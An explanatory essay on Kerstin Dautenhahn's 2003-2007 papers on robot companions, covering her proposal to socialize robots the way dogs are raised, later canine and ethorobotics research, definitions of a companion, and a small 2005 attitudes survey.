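# Kerstin Dautenhahn's "Robots we like to live with" and the idea of the robot companion

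## Dautenhahn, the Cogniron project and the papers of 2003 to 2007

Kerstin Dautenhahn is a roboticist who studies how people and robots interact. Between 2003 and 2007, while she worked at the University of Hertfordshire in England, she wrote a series of papers on what kind of robot people would want to share a home with. Her answer was a robot companion, which does useful tasks in a way that people find socially acceptable. In 2004 she proposed a way that a robot might come to behave like this, based on how people raise dogs. Its makers would form its basic social behaviour early, before it entered a home, and the robot would then adjust to the household it joined. Whether the proposal was a workable plan or mainly a helpful comparison depends a good deal on what robots of the time could do and how much evidence she and her colleagues had.

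Dautenhahn, who came to robots from biology, took a diploma in biology in 1990 and a doctorate in natural sciences in 1993, both at the University of Bielefeld in Germany, according to her current University of Waterloo staff profile, *Kerstin Dautenhahn, Dr. rer. nat*. She founded the Adaptive Systems Research Group at Hertfordshire and helped to run it from 2000 until August 2018, when she moved to Waterloo in Canada, according to an older Waterloo profile, *Kerstin Dautenhahn*. Waterloo announced her Tier 1 Canada Research Chair in Socially Intelligent Robotics on 29 October 2025 in *Two profs named Canada Research Chairs*. In November 2026 she still held the chair, alongside a visiting professorship at Hertfordshire. Her subject has changed little. The chair supports work on robots that "learn to personalize assistance", according to the University of Waterloo's *Kerstin Dautenhahn named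 Canada Research Chair in Socially Intelligent Robotics (Tier 1)* (2025).

Two lines of earlier work led up to the companion papers. One concerned socially intelligent agents, which are programs or robots with some of the social skills of people and other animals. In the 1990s many researchers who wanted robots to act together copied ants, which live in large anonymous groups where no individual matters. Dautenhahn was more interested in mammals and birds, which know each other individually and form relationships. With the roboticist Aude Billard she defined social robots as members of a mixed group, of robots or humans, that recognise each other, communicate explicitly and learn from each other. They also have histories, meaning that they interpret the world through their own past experience. This is a step towards a robot that fits a particular household. Fong, Nourbakhsh and Dautenhahn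 (2002) quote Dautenhahn and Billard's definition near the start of *A Survey of Socially Interactive Robots*.

The other line of research concerned autism. In the Aurora project, Dautenhahn and her colleagues let children with autism play freely, one or two at a time, with small mobile robots that moved on their own. The play gave the children a chance to practise taking turns and to communicate with the other children or adults in the room. The group also tried Robota, a humanoid doll, to see whether it would encourage the children to imitate. Dautenhahn and Iain Werry used observation methods from ethology, the study of animal behaviour, to compare play with a robotic toy against play with an ordinary one. Fong and colleagues wrote that, as of 2002, researchers still needed evaluation techniques to show that robots made a difference compared with other means of therapy.

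### What social robots could do around 2004

Terrence Fong and Illah Nourbakhsh, who worked at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, wrote a survey with Dautenhahn that is the best guide to the field just before the companion papers. The journal version, *A survey of socially interactive robots* (Fong, Nourbakhsh and Dautenhahn, 2003), contains the definitions and the taxonomy. The longer technical report of November 2002 also describes the robots themselves.

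The three used "socially interactive robot" for any robot in which social interaction plays a key role. The phrase separated such machines from, say, a remote-controlled vehicle, which a person also interacts with, though not socially. They then listed seven "human social" characteristics:

- expressing or perceiving emotions
- communicating in high-level dialogue
- learning or recognising models of other agents
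- establishing or maintaining social relationships
- using natural cues such as gaze and gesture
- showing a distinctive personality and character
- possibly learning or developing social competencies

This broad definition covers both Kismet, a robot head at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whose only purpose was to engage people socially, and robots that follow social norms in order to do some other job. Dautenhahn's companion is of the second kind, since it has tasks to do.

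Fong and colleagues also divided the field by design approach. Some designers build robots whose internal workings simulate the social intelligence of living creatures, drawing on ethology or developmental psychology. Others only want a robot to appear socially competent, however it works inside. That appearance may be enough for a brief encounter, and recorded speech can sometimes provide it.

Most of the working robots in the survey had one narrow job. Pearl, a robot for nursing homes, reminded residents to eat or use the toilet and could lead them to the exercise room at their walking pace. CERO fetched and carried things in an office for people with motor impairments. Minerva guided visitors through a Smithsonian museum for two weeks, with a motorised face that went from happy to angry the longer people blocked its path. Rhino, an earlier guide robot without a face, was about 20% slower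 in giving tours of a German museum. This is some evidence that showing emotion helps a robot do its job, but the two robots worked in different buildings with different crowds, and Fong and colleagues point out that museum trials lack proper controls.

The robots that people could buy for the home were mostly toys. Sony's robot dog Aibo could chase a brightly coloured ball, and its second generation could detect 75 voice commands. NEC's PaPeRo recognised 650 spoken phrases. Paro, a robotic baby seal, substituted for animal therapy in places that could not admit animals. None of them could converse as a person does, an ability the survey lists as a grand challenge.

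Expectations for personal robots far exceeded what existing robots could do. Cynthia Breazeal, who had built Kismet and knew this gap first-hand, told a symposium of the US National Academy of Engineering that ordinary consumers want personal robots they can communicate with, work with as partners and teach new skills (*Designing Socially Intelligent Robots*, 2005). In *What is a Robot Companion*, Dautenhahn, Woods and colleagues cite a United Nations forecast of almost 2.5 million entertainment and leisure robots in homes by 2007, up from 137,000. The tasks they list for an ideal home companion include education, security, keeping a diary, entertainment and delivering messages, but they add that no existing robot could perform a combination of these efficiently, accurately and robustly.

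Homes were much harder for robots than factories. A factory is laid out for the machine, and parts arrive in the same place each time, so a robot can do very well by repeating a fixed program. In *Methodology & Themes of Human-Robot Interaction*, Dautenhahn (2007) accepted that robots with hardwired behaviour might suit such places but predicted that they "will fail dramatically" in homes and offices. Part of the difficulty was robot perception, which was still an open problem. A home robot has to notice, for example, that someone is sitting on the sofa reading a newspaper. It also has to read gestures and glances, many of which people produce without being aware of it.

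How long a robot spends with a person also matters. A museum guide robot meets each visitor once and can treat them all alike. Fong and colleagues wrote that once a robot becomes part of a person's life, it will need to treat that person as a distinct individual. Dautenhahn's later work on personalization, which means adjusting a robot to the particular people it lives with, starts from this requirement.

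### Four terms from the study of people and robots

Human-robot interaction, or HRI, is the study of how people and robots interact and how to design robots for that interaction. It draws on psychology as much as on engineering. A typical early experiment used Vikia, a robot with the computer-drawn face of a woman, which tried to stop passers-by and get them to answer a short poll. Allison Bruce, Nourbakhsh and Reid Simmons tested the robot with and without the face, and with and without movements that showed attention to the person. Their results suggested that both features could make people more willing to engage with it. Such experiments were scarce. Many researchers believed that social abilities would make robots easier to use, but Fong and colleagues found little experimental evidence either way.

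People readily anthropomorphise, which means they ascribe human qualities to things that are not human. Bumby and Dautenhahn asked 38 schoolchildren to draw a robot and write a story about it, and then let them meet two small robots running very simple behaviours. The children tended to give the robots in their stories free will, and most attributed preferences, emotions and male gender to robots without being prompted. Designers can use this tendency by giving a robot a face, which makes it easier to approach, but users may then expect abilities the robot lacks. To prevent this, Fong and colleagues advised keeping a certain amount of "robot-ness" in a robot's looks.

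The novelty effect is the extra interest people take in a new device, which fades with repeated use. In *Robots We Like to Live With?!*, Dautenhahn (2004) warned that it fades quickly and cited, among other work, a field trial in which Takayuki Kanda and colleagues used robots as peer tutors for children. Toy sales offer a cruder example. My Real Baby, a robotic doll from Hasbro and iRobot, babbled in single syllables when new and in longer strings after days and weeks of play, evidently to hold a child's attention. Such dolls sold strongly at first, as a fad, but sales then fell short of expectations and My Real Baby went out of production. Price or competition may have mattered as much as boredom. The novelty effect is a serious problem for robots meant to stay in a household for years, and it affects research as well as sales, because an hour-long experiment may measure little other than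 novelty.

In a Wizard-of-Oz study, a hidden person controls the robot, in part or in full, while the participant believes that it acts alone. For example, a volunteer might ask a robot to bring a drink from the kitchen and then rate it as a helper, unaware that an experimenter in the next room heard the request and steered the robot. The method lets researchers study abilities that no robot yet has, which appealed to those who had ideas about companions but whose machines could barely cross a room unaided. They learn how people react to such a robot, but not whether anyone can build it.

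### Cogniron

European money funded much of the companion research at Hertfordshire. Cogniron, short for "The Cognitive Robot Companion", was a project of the European Commission's Sixth Framework Programme for research. It ran from 1 January 2004 to 29 February 2008, according to Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft's *The cognitive robot companion*. Raja Chatila of LAAS-CNRS, a laboratory of the French national research centre, coordinated the project, and its partners included Hertfordshire and the German research organisation Fraunhofer. The Commission funded it within an initiative called "Beyond Robotics", as Chatila notes in *The European "Cognitive Robot Companion" Project* (2005).

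The project aimed for a robot that could act as a helpful companion to people in everyday life, according to its entry in CORDIS, the Commission's database of research projects. The partners promised methods, algorithms and architectures, along with long-term experiments on real robots, but not a finished product. The robot's uses remained rather open. In innovations-report's *I Robot, your companion*, Chatila mentioned help for disabled and elderly people, or for the general population. When the uses sounded trivial, he asked what use a personal computer had been in the 1970s. The comparison is fair up to a point, but the same argument would defend any technology whose uses nobody can yet name.

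In the project's stated objectives, the partners described the robot as an "artificial creature" as well as a device, one that would go through continuous learning, training and education until it matured into a true companion. Dautenhahn's 2004 proposal shared this idea that a robot should grow into its role with the programme that funded her work. She had also written with Billard on robots and developmental psychology in 1999. Her 2004 proposal added the example of a particular animal and an account of how that animal grows up.

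Several Cogniron partners ran experiments with the PeopleBot, a research robot about as tall as a person and plainly mechanical in appearance. At Hertfordshire it moved around a simulated living room at 0.2 to 0.8 metres per second, at most a slow walking pace. People in these studies gave their opinions about robot companions just after meeting this robot.

### The papers in order

Five papers carry the argument from 2003 to 2007.

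- In 2003, in the journal *Robotica*, Dautenhahn asked what roles robots could have in human society. She argued from her research in autism therapy.
- In September 2004, at an IEEE workshop in Kurashiki, Japan, Dautenhahn asked how a robot could become a lifelong companion that suits the people it lives with. *Robots We Like to Live With?!* is an argument and reports no data.
- In 2005 Dautenhahn and colleagues asked what people want from a robot companion: whether they would accept one at all, what it should do, and how it should look and behave. This is a report of data, from questionnaires that 28 adults filled in around a session with a PeopleBot.
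- In 2007 Dautenhahn, in *Socially intelligent robots*, asked what social skills a robot needs, and how the answer varies with its use. The paper appeared in *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society B*. It combines argument with a review of earlier research, on companions and on robots as toys for children with autism.
- Also in 2007, in her methodology paper, Dautenhahn asked how researchers should study human-robot interaction when groups could hardly ever reproduce each other's results. This too is an argument, with examples from other people's studies.

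Only the 2005 study set out to report new measurements, and its questions were about attitudes. Dautenhahn and her colleagues did not compare a robot raised in the way she had proposed with one whose behaviour was fixed from the start. Support for the 2004 proposal therefore comes mainly from its reasoning about dogs.

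## The 2004 proposal to raise robots as dogs are raised

Before discussing dogs in her 2004 paper, Dautenhahn described a dispute about how much control people should keep over their software. Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory and Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland had debated this at two conferences in 1997, and a magazine printed excerpts as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997).

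Maes wanted people to delegate work to software agents, programs that learn a user's habits and interests and act for the user without waiting for instructions. She compared them to a travel agent who buys a ticket knowing what the client likes. She reasoned that the Web changed constantly, that most new users were not experts, and that people with too much to do have to hand some of it over. Shneiderman preferred "direct manipulation", his 1982 term for interfaces in which users point at things, see the effect at once and can reverse it. His FilmFinder displayed 1,500 films as dots, and users could drag a slider to remove the ones that ran too long. He argued that people who feel in control can take responsibility for their decisions.

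During the second debate, Maes suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a kind of agent. Alan Wexelblat was photographing them with it as they spoke. He did not know that the camera focused on a narrow area in the centre of the picture, and almost all his photographs came out blurred. Shneiderman took this as evidence that agents do not always do what people expect, and that using them well takes some knowledge.

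Dautenhahn restated the dispute for robots, asking whether people want a robot under their total control or one with its own agenda, which they can train and which gets to know them. She allowed for a continuum between the two, with different answers for different uses. People already share their homes with animals that they do not fully control and that could hurt them, and she thought this was a good guide to how they might live with robots.

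### How a puppy becomes a pet

Dautenhahn pointed out that people all over the world keep dogs as companions, even though dogs cannot read, play chess or solve complicated problems. Her account of how dogs grow up comes from *Dogs* (2001), by Raymond and Lorna Coppinger, and centres on a critical period, a limited time early in an animal's life when social experience has its strongest and most lasting effect.

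The Coppingers put the onset of fear of hazards at about 19 days in wolves and about 49 days in dogs. A fearful animal is hard to introduce to people, so people have very little time to tame a wolf and longer to socialize a dog. A dog's window for social learning closes at about 16 weeks, and most of its brain growth happens within that time. Later training can modify a dog's personality, but Dautenhahn described the basic patterns as "set for life".

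Two kinds of sheepdog show how this works. Wolves and their relatives hunt by orienting towards the prey, eyeing it, stalking it, chasing it, biting to hold it, biting to kill it and then dissecting it. In border collies, this behaviour begins while the social window is open, so puppies chase each other in play and chasing becomes part of their social personality. In livestock-guarding dogs, it begins only after the window has closed, so it never enters their social play. A guarding dog that spends its first 16 weeks among sheep will follow them, greet them and treat them as its main companions for the rest of its life.

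The order of events in this example is interesting for robots. A maker might, for instance, settle how a robot moves around people before switching on its arm, so that grabbing never becomes part of how it approaches them. Dautenhahn did not go into this detail. She concluded more broadly that breeders and early company can produce animals with very different social personalities from the same inherited repertoire of behaviour.

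### What newer research on dogs supports

Later research supports the general idea better than the details. *Dogs, but Not Wolves, Lose Their Sensitivity Toward Novelty With Age* (Hansen Wheat, van der Bijl and Temrin, 2019) compared 13 wolves and 12 dogs hand-raised under the same conditions. Every four weeks, from 6 to 26 weeks of age, the researchers left each animal alone with an unfamiliar object, such as an upturned wheelbarrow, and timed how long it took to come within a metre. The Coppingers' figures imply that at six weeks wolves should already be fearful and dogs should not, but a difference appeared only at 18 weeks, because the dogs had become bolder and the wolves had not changed. Testing started too late to check the 19-day figure itself, and it measured fear of objects rather than fear of people. Still, the result casts some doubt on the idea that dogs are easier to tame because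 their fear begins later.

McEvoy, Baqueiro Espinosa and colleagues (2022) write in *Canine Socialisation* that researchers now usually call the period "sensitive" rather than "critical", because what a puppy learns in it can still change. They give 3 to 12 weeks as the accepted range and add that the timing varies between breeds. Much of the experimental work is over 50 years old, and some of the studies were very small. In a well-known experiment from 1961, the group of puppies that took best to a human handler had first spent time with people at nine weeks, but that group had only three puppies.

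Early experience seems to affect how fearful and aggressive dogs become. *Inadequate socialisation, inactivity, and urban living environment are associated with social fearfulness* surveyed 6,000 dogs and found that a lack of socialization between 7 and 16 weeks had the strongest association with fear of strangers and of other dogs. In *Influence of early life adversity and breed on aggression and fear*, Espinosa, Zapata and colleagues (2025) collected owners' reports on 4,497 dogs. Dogs that had suffered adversity such as injury, abuse or rehoming in their first six months averaged 1.93 for aggression and 2.21 for fear, against 1.82 and 2.06 for the others. These differences are small and varied by breed, with hardly any among Labradors. Both surveys rely on owners' reports, and a puppy that is already timid may be socialized less because it gets out less.

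The behaviour of guarding dogs depends a good deal on breeding as well as on early socialization. *Selection Signatures in Italian Livestock Guardian and Herding Shepherd Dogs* attributes their bond with the herd to early socialization, but suggests that they probably do not prey on it because of selection. Breeds can also differ in when behaviours appear. In *A Descriptive Methodology for Studying the Ontogeny of Object Play*, Davis, Partin and colleagues (2023) found that many kinds of play began later in Welsh terriers than in poodles or vizslas, although they did not study collies or guarding dogs.

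Growing up with livestock doesn't guarantee that a dog will become attached to them, either. McKellar, Kreplins and Fleming (2023), in *Chicken's best friend?*, put GPS collars on two Maremmas, a guarding breed, that had grown up among chickens. On nights when the dogs could roam the farm, 96% of the readings were near the farmhouse and about 0.1% were near the chickens. These two dogs evidently preferred people, but two is a very small sample, and guarding dogs generally do stay with sheep.

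Dautenhahn also wrote that a puppy learns its position in the family hierarchy. Describing dogs in terms of hierarchy has become controversial, largely because some popular trainers use "dominance" to justify painful methods. Wynne (2021), in *The Indispensable Dog*, defends the narrower sense used in ethology, in which a dominant animal is one that fairly consistently gets first access to food, shelter or mates. Dogs form hierarchies of this kind, and in direct comparisons theirs are steeper than those of wolves. Wynne describes people as "super-dominant" over dogs because they control everything a dog needs. This part of the model fits robots poorly because a robot does not want food or the best place on the sofa, so its owner gains no power over it by controlling them.

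### From the laboratory to the home

Dautenhahn acknowledged that no robot at the time developed through nature and nurture in any serious sense. She therefore asked readers to imagine a "wild type", a robot with a huge repertoire of behaviours that experience could modify and add to. Its upbringing would have three phases.

In phase one, researchers run user studies to find out how people respond to different robot behaviours and appearances, and how their responses vary with the task, the place and the person. Dautenhahn expected this work never to finish, since it covers the whole field of human-robot interaction.

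In phase two, trainers socialize the robot in a laboratory. They test and refine a prototype, using what researchers know about its likely users and tasks, to set its default behaviour. This critical period forms the robot's basic personality. Trainers could produce several "breeds" this way, and a family would choose one as it might choose a breed of dog.

The third phase is personalization, which starts with the makers learning what they can in advance about the family and its home. Once in the home, the robot has to recognise each person, know how they are related and keep adjusting its defaults from experience, for example as children grow up. Working guard dogs similarly have to get to know the conditions of each farm, according to *Guard dog behaviour (Canis lupus familiaris) towards various animal species and humans*.

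Dautenhahn distinguished individualized robots, no two of which are the same, from personalized robots, whose differences reflect the needs of the people and places around them. A manufacturer that gave every robot a random voice and walking speed would individualize its robots without personalizing them. In Dautenhahn's scheme, two robots of one breed leave the laboratory with identical settings and become different because they live in different homes.

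Unlike a puppy, Dautenhahn's robot would reach its owner after its critical period had ended. Breeders hand over puppies from about eight weeks, during the socialization period, so the new family does part of the shaping. She proposed socializing the robot beforehand because she doubted that people would put as much time into this as they put into a dog. She also suggested that people would like socialized robots for the same reason that many prefer a puppy they can shape to an old dog with settled habits, although a robot already socialized in her laboratory would be rather closer to the old dog.

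### Whether the argument holds

Dautenhahn's case for raising robots in this way, instead of programming all their behaviour in advance, comes down to four claims:

1. People differ so much in their needs and tastes that no single robot will suit them all.
2. Designers cannot foresee the habits of every household, so they cannot program suitable behaviour in advance.
3. Early shaping gives a robot a stable personality, which makes it predictable enough to live with.
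4. A socialized robot will get along with people "voluntarily", without imposed rules.

People clearly differ, but this alone does not favour a robot that learns. Shneiderman also wanted to accommodate differences between users, and a robot with many adjustable settings might do so. The problem of foresight is a better reason for learning. A family has many habits that would be tedious to enter in a menu, such as who naps in the afternoon and must not be disturbed, and some that nobody would think of entering. But this supports learning in the home rather than in the laboratory, where trainers know no more about a particular family than programmers do. Dautenhahn's separate argument for the laboratory phase was that a robot is unlikely to learn about its social environment efficiently from scratch. This is a good reason to give it sensible defaults, though programmers could perhaps supply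 those too.

The claim about personality is her main answer to Shneiderman's worry about unpredictable agents. People do not control their friends, but they know roughly what their friends are like and need not relearn it at every meeting. Dog owners seem to value something similar. Scimex's *Robot pets could learn a thing or 7* describes research identifying seven categories of dog behaviour that owners considered important, including "consistency and predictability".

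However, a robot that learns throughout its life could drift away from the character its owners chose. Dautenhahn replies that later experience modifies a personality without replacing its basic patterns. For example, a robot might always keep out of people's way while learning that one of them likes the radio on at breakfast. This seems workable if someone can decide which behaviours should stay fixed, and she left the relevant details to future user studies. A stable character also helps only people who understand it. Shneiderman's camera behaved quite consistently but still surprised a man who did not know its rule.

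Dautenhahn's claim that socialized robots could do without imposed rules, such as Isaac Asimov's laws, is much harder to accept. Asimov's fictional laws forbid robots to harm people and require them to obey orders and protect themselves, in that order of priority. Dautenhahn thought socialized robots would try to get along with people because people were part of their social environment, and that they "might ultimately even begin to like us".

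Dogs, however, are born with dispositions that come from at least 15,000 years of domestication. Hansen Wheat and colleagues tested wolves and dogs that had been raised the same way, and the wolves were as wary of new objects at six months as they had been at six weeks. Robots have no such ancestry. Dautenhahn could reply that engineers choose what goes into the wild type, so they can build in friendly dispositions and leave out anything like a killing bite. But then the robot would be safe mainly because of its design. Built-in dispositions, and the defaults that trainers fix in the laboratory, are also not very different from imposed rules, because in each case the maker decides what counts as good behaviour.

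Dautenhahn remarked that it is easy to guess what sort of environment an angry, aggressive dog grew up in, and that a robot raised in a caring environment would probably turn out benign. She accepted that a bad environment could have the opposite effect, writing that socialization might affect whether robots become "our best friends or worst enemies". Her scheme offers some protection because trainers test the robot before any family gets it. They could also copy the settings of a robot that turned out well, which no dog breeder can do, although any fault they missed would go into every copy. After that, people would have the sort of social influence over a robot that parents have over children, which Dautenhahn conceded is never complete.

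People socialize dogs but also control them with leads, fences and muzzles, and dogs still hurt people. McEvoy and colleagues cite a study in which hospital admissions for dog bites rose from 6.34 to 14.9 per 100,000 people between 1998 and 2018. If dogs are the model, robots would still need imposed rules in addition to socialization.

### Robots that borrow dogs' signals

Ethologists in Budapest did the most with the dog model, and they were more interested in adult dogs than in puppies. Miklósi and Gácsi (2012), in *On the Utilization of Social Animals as a Model for Social Robotics*, argued that designers should see all social robots as companions and pay more attention to how different species interact. Gácsi, Szakadát and Miklósi (2013), in *Assistance dogs provide a useful behavioral model to enrich communicative skills*, credited Dautenhahn with suggesting that non-human social animals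 could serve as models.

The Budapest researchers later called their approach ethorobotics. *Ethorobotics* (Miklósi, Korondi and colleagues, 2017) argues that designers should begin with a robot's function and surroundings, which together make up its niche, then build whatever body suits that niche and add social behaviour that people can understand. Dogs are the main evidence that this can work, since people cooperate closely with them even though dogs look and behave so differently from humans. This approach also avoids the "uncanny valley", the unease that people may feel about robots that look almost human.

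At Hertfordshire, Dautenhahn and her colleagues worked with the Budapest group on a robot that did the job of a hearing dog, which alerts a deaf owner to sounds. A trained dog gets its owner's attention, leads the way while looking back to check that the owner is following, and waits if not. Koay, Lakatos and colleagues (2013), in *Hey! There is someone at your door*, gave a robot these behaviours and had it lead people to the front door and to a microwave oven. The participants listened to loud music through earphones so that they could not hear the sounds themselves. The experimenter controlled the robot, in what is called a Wizard-of-Oz study, and followed the dogs' strategy. People with no training understood what the robot was signalling them to do, and its head movements and gaze were important in this. The study did not show whether a robot could determine when to use these signals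 without a human operator.

The signals did not depend on a doglike body. Lakatos, Gácsi and colleagues, in *Dog-Inspired Social Behaviour in Robots with Different Embodiments*, put the same behaviour on four very different machines, including one with a camera sensor for a head and another with an expressive face and two arms. In the follow-up study, appearance had only a minor effect on whether people recognised the robots' goals, according to Faragó, Gácsi and colleagues, in *Why is a dog-behaviour-inspired social robot not a doggy-robot?*

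Dogs may also be a model for how robots should behave when they fail. Gácsi and colleagues gave trained assistance dogs a retrieving task they could not complete. The dogs communicated with their owners, persisted with the task and showed signs of inner conflict, a category that includes yawning and mouth-licking. In a questionnaire, owners indicated that such behaviour made them less disappointed, and the researchers proposed similar behaviour for assistance robots. The same owners expected future robots to be fairly competent but could not imagine them as emotional companions, which made them less willing to accept one. Klumpe, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Social bonding between humans, animals, and robots*, found that real dogs outperformed Sony's Aibo as social companions.

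Faragó, Miklósi and colleagues (2014) proposed family dogs as a model for companion robots in *Social behaviours in dog-owner interactions can serve as a model*, but other roboticists doubted the approach in their commentaries. Dahl objected that not everyone understands dogs, and questioned whether such a subservient animal could be a model for a robot coach, which needs some authority. Faragó and colleagues replied that even people with little experience of dogs can match barks to the right emotional states, and that guide dogs and their blind owners take turns leading, depending on which knows more about the way ahead. Fischer preferred to study how people deal with each other and with robots. Faragó and colleagues granted that some robots will need human abilities such as speech, so the dog model is most useful for robots that don't need much conversation.

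The hearing robots followed the same flowchart for everybody, so they lacked the personalization of Dautenhahn's third phase. That phase first requires a robot that can cope in a real home without staff present. Gross (2019) tested this with two autonomous companion robots, which spent a week in each of 20 homes in Erfurt, Germany, with residents aged 62 to 94 who lived alone. A week is long enough to see how people get used to a robot, but too short to see whether a robot can adapt to a person whose habits change over the years. One direct test of phase three would be to put identical robots in different homes for several months, swap them, and see whether each family wants its own robot back, as it should if personalization has worked.

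## Companion, assistant, friend or tool

Dautenhahn's 2007 definition of a companion concerns what a robot does for people and how it does it, and does not require affection. A family that wanted its own robot back might have grown fond of it, or might just be used to a machine that could find their cups. Either reason is compatible with her definition, which she published four years after a broader list of the roles that robots might have in society.

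### Six roles for a robot

Dautenhahn, Campbell and Syrdal (2015), in *Does anyone want to talk to me?*, list six roles from her 2003 *Robotica* paper. Here they are, with an illustration of each:

- A machine that operates without human contact, such as a welding robot in a fenced-off part of a factory.
- A tool in the hands of a human operator, such as a remote-controlled vehicle that someone drives into a damaged building.
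- A peer, which belongs to a place where people live or work, such as a robot that shares a family's home.
- A persuasive machine, which influences what people think or do, such as a robot that coaxes a patient through an exercise routine.
- A social mediator, which helps people deal with each other. For example, a child with autism might want to show a robot to an adult, and the two might then start to play together.
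- A model social actor, which demonstrates social behaviour, such as waving hello, for someone to copy.

These roles describe how a robot relates to people, so one machine can have several of them. Pearl, the nursing-home robot, was a persuasive machine when it reminded residents to eat and more of a peer when it walked beside them to the exercise room. The list also draws heavily on Dautenhahn's autism research. According to *User Needs and Preferences for Multimodal Interaction in Social Robots*, she described the robots in those projects as social mediators and as therapeutic playmates, which draw a child into social behaviour through play.

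The 2003 list of roles includes neither "companion" nor "friend". A home companion is probably closest to a peer, though it becomes something like a tool when someone sends it to fetch a drink. Other researchers have since added mentor, team member and learner.

Most of these words originally described people. Dautenhahn, Campbell and Syrdal warn that anyone who takes "assistant" or "carer" literally will expect a robot to have human qualities it lacks, such as emotional intelligence and moral judgement. "Companion" has the same drawback, perhaps more so, since in everyday English a companion is someone whose company a person enjoys.

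### The two parts of the definition

In her 2007 Royal Society paper, Dautenhahn argued that robots need social skills in many of the areas where they work with people. How much skill they need, and what manner suits them, depends on the job. Dautenhahn and colleagues had pointed out in 2005 that a robot that delivers hospital meals or guards a building needs fairly little social skill. They also cited experiments by Goetz and colleagues in which people preferred a playful robot for a light-hearted game and a serious one for a health-related exercise routine.

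*Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots*, an interview study, gives examples from three industries. A factory robot might work out from an engineer's face and words that a part is too heavy to hold. A hospitality robot might be polite to an elderly guest and funny with a child, and a care robot might speak faster when someone signals urgency.

A companion needs more social skill than most robots because it deals with the same people repeatedly over a long time. Dautenhahn defines a companion as a robot that does a range of useful tasks in a socially acceptable manner. The Hertfordshire group later added that this manner should also be comfortable and effective for the people around the robot.

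A robot vacuum cleaner is useful, but it does only one task, and the definition requires a range. There is also little in its behaviour to judge as good or bad manners, because vacuuming involves so little interaction with people. That made the task suitable for early home robots, and an owner can avoid most of the remaining interaction by running the machine while everyone is out. A cleaner that noticed a sleeping baby and left the hall until later would better meet the second part of the definition, but it would still do only one task.

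Paro, the robotic seal, has the opposite problem. People can enjoy its company, but it cannot help with chores or assist anyone who has trouble moving around, as the anthropologist Kathleen Richardson (2007) noted in *My friend the robot*. Comforting a lonely person could count as a useful task, but Paro would still not perform a range of useful tasks.

Dautenhahn has not always applied the definition so strictly. In 2015 she, Campbell and Syrdal described pet-like robots such as Paro as successful companions. They also remarked that robots for play are easier to build than robots that give physical help, which have to handle objects and move around a home safely. This may partly explain why so many of the companion robots that people could buy were pets or toys.

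A robot butler would satisfy both parts. Dautenhahn and colleagues suggested that designers look at how butlers train, because a competent butler has to wait discreetly for an order and know when to speak. A butler also answers the door and the telephone, sees to meals and keeps the house secure. The example shows that a companion in Dautenhahn's sense need not be a friend, since a butler can do the job superbly and the employer can be well satisfied without either liking the other. Robohub's *Robot companions are coming into our homes* (2016) gives a very similar definition and concludes that a companion's first goal is to assist people.

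### Whether a robot could like anyone

Dautenhahn was more hopeful about affection in the 2004 paper, where she wrote that socialized robots might one day "begin to like us". In February 2007 she told Richardson that "we have to be careful how we use the term 'relationship'". She said she had a "relationship" with her car, though not the sort she would have with a person, and that robots "are not sentient creatures".

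Her abstracts show a similar shift. In 2004 Dautenhahn wrote of possible social relationships between robots and humans without reservation. In 2007 she put "social relationships" and "social behaviour" in quotation marks, and ended the paper by examining different paradigms for such relationships.

The two positions are compatible. Her earlier remark was a guess about what might "ultimately" happen, and her later one was about robots as they were in 2007. She could have believed that no existing robot was able to like anyone but that some future robot would be. Still, her emphasis changed, apparently quickly. Only a year after the dog paper, she and her colleagues placed friendship and childcare in a "human domain" of roles that only a human can perform.

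She also told Richardson that the human-like features on her robots were mainly an interface, because people like to know where to look and speak when they talk to a machine. None of this weakens the 2007 definition, which doesn't require robots to like people.

### What 28 people wanted in 2005

Dautenhahn and colleagues asked 28 adults at the University of Hertfordshire about the roles a robot could have. All were students, researchers or academic staff, half had a background in technology, and none was over 55. Each took part in two trials with a PeopleBot in a simulated living room and then answered questions about future robots in the home.

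| What participants favoured | Share |
|---|---|
| Computing technology in the home | 82% |
| A robot companion in the home | just under 40% |
| Role: assistant | 79% |
| Role: machine or appliance | 71% |
| Role: servant | 46% |
| Role: friend, or mate | under 18% each |
| Task: vacuuming | 96.4% |
| Task: looking after children | 10.7% |
| Predictable or highly predictable behaviour | about 90% |
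| A controllable or highly controllable robot | 71% |
| Human-like communication | 71% |
| Human-like behaviour | 36% |
| Human-like appearance | 29% |

In their abstract, the researchers wrote that a "large proportion" of participants were in favour of a robot companion. This is generous, because just under 40% of the 28 participants were in favour. That is 11 people, fewer than half as many as the 23 who liked having computing technology at home. Even a random sample of this size would only narrow the true share to between about 24% and 58%, and these participants were volunteers from a single university.

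In an earlier pilot study by Khan, 70% of respondents thought a service robot in the home was a positive idea, but they had seen only still pictures of robots. Dautenhahn and her colleagues suggested that their participants were more used to computers than to robots, and added that few opposed the idea completely. That seems plausible, but meeting a slow, mechanical-looking PeopleBot may also have put some people off. The researchers acknowledged that they could not tell how much the trials had influenced opinions.

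The answers about roles are more informative. Participants said yes or no to each role separately, so at least half of them must have chosen both "assistant" and "machine". They evidently saw no conflict between a robot assisting people and being a household appliance. Younger participants were more open to a robot friend, while none of the older ones wanted one. This was the only age difference the researchers found, and with so few people and so many comparisons, it could easily be due to chance.

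All but one of the participants wanted a robot that could vacuum, and only three wanted one that could look after their children. Security, entertainment and gardening were also popular. Dautenhahn and her colleagues observed that childcare and friendship are the hardest roles to specify in advance. People mostly wanted robots for jobs that designers can specify fairly well, which are also the jobs for which a robot needs the least upbringing. This is awkward for the 2004 proposal, which relied partly on the claim that designers cannot foresee what a robot in a home will need to do.

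The answers about human likeness fit Dautenhahn's remark about interfaces rather well. Most participants wanted to communicate with a robot much as they would with a person, but far fewer wanted it to look or behave like one.

### Robotiquette

The second part of the definition requires some idea of what Dautenhahn called "robotiquette", the social rules for robot behaviour that people find comfortable and acceptable. She and Bernard Ogden had written about "robotic etiquette" in 2000, when they were interested in how a robot could be polite through the way it moved and where it stood. The Cogniron project took up the idea, and Dautenhahn made it one of the two main examples in her 2007 paper, alongside the toys for children with autism.

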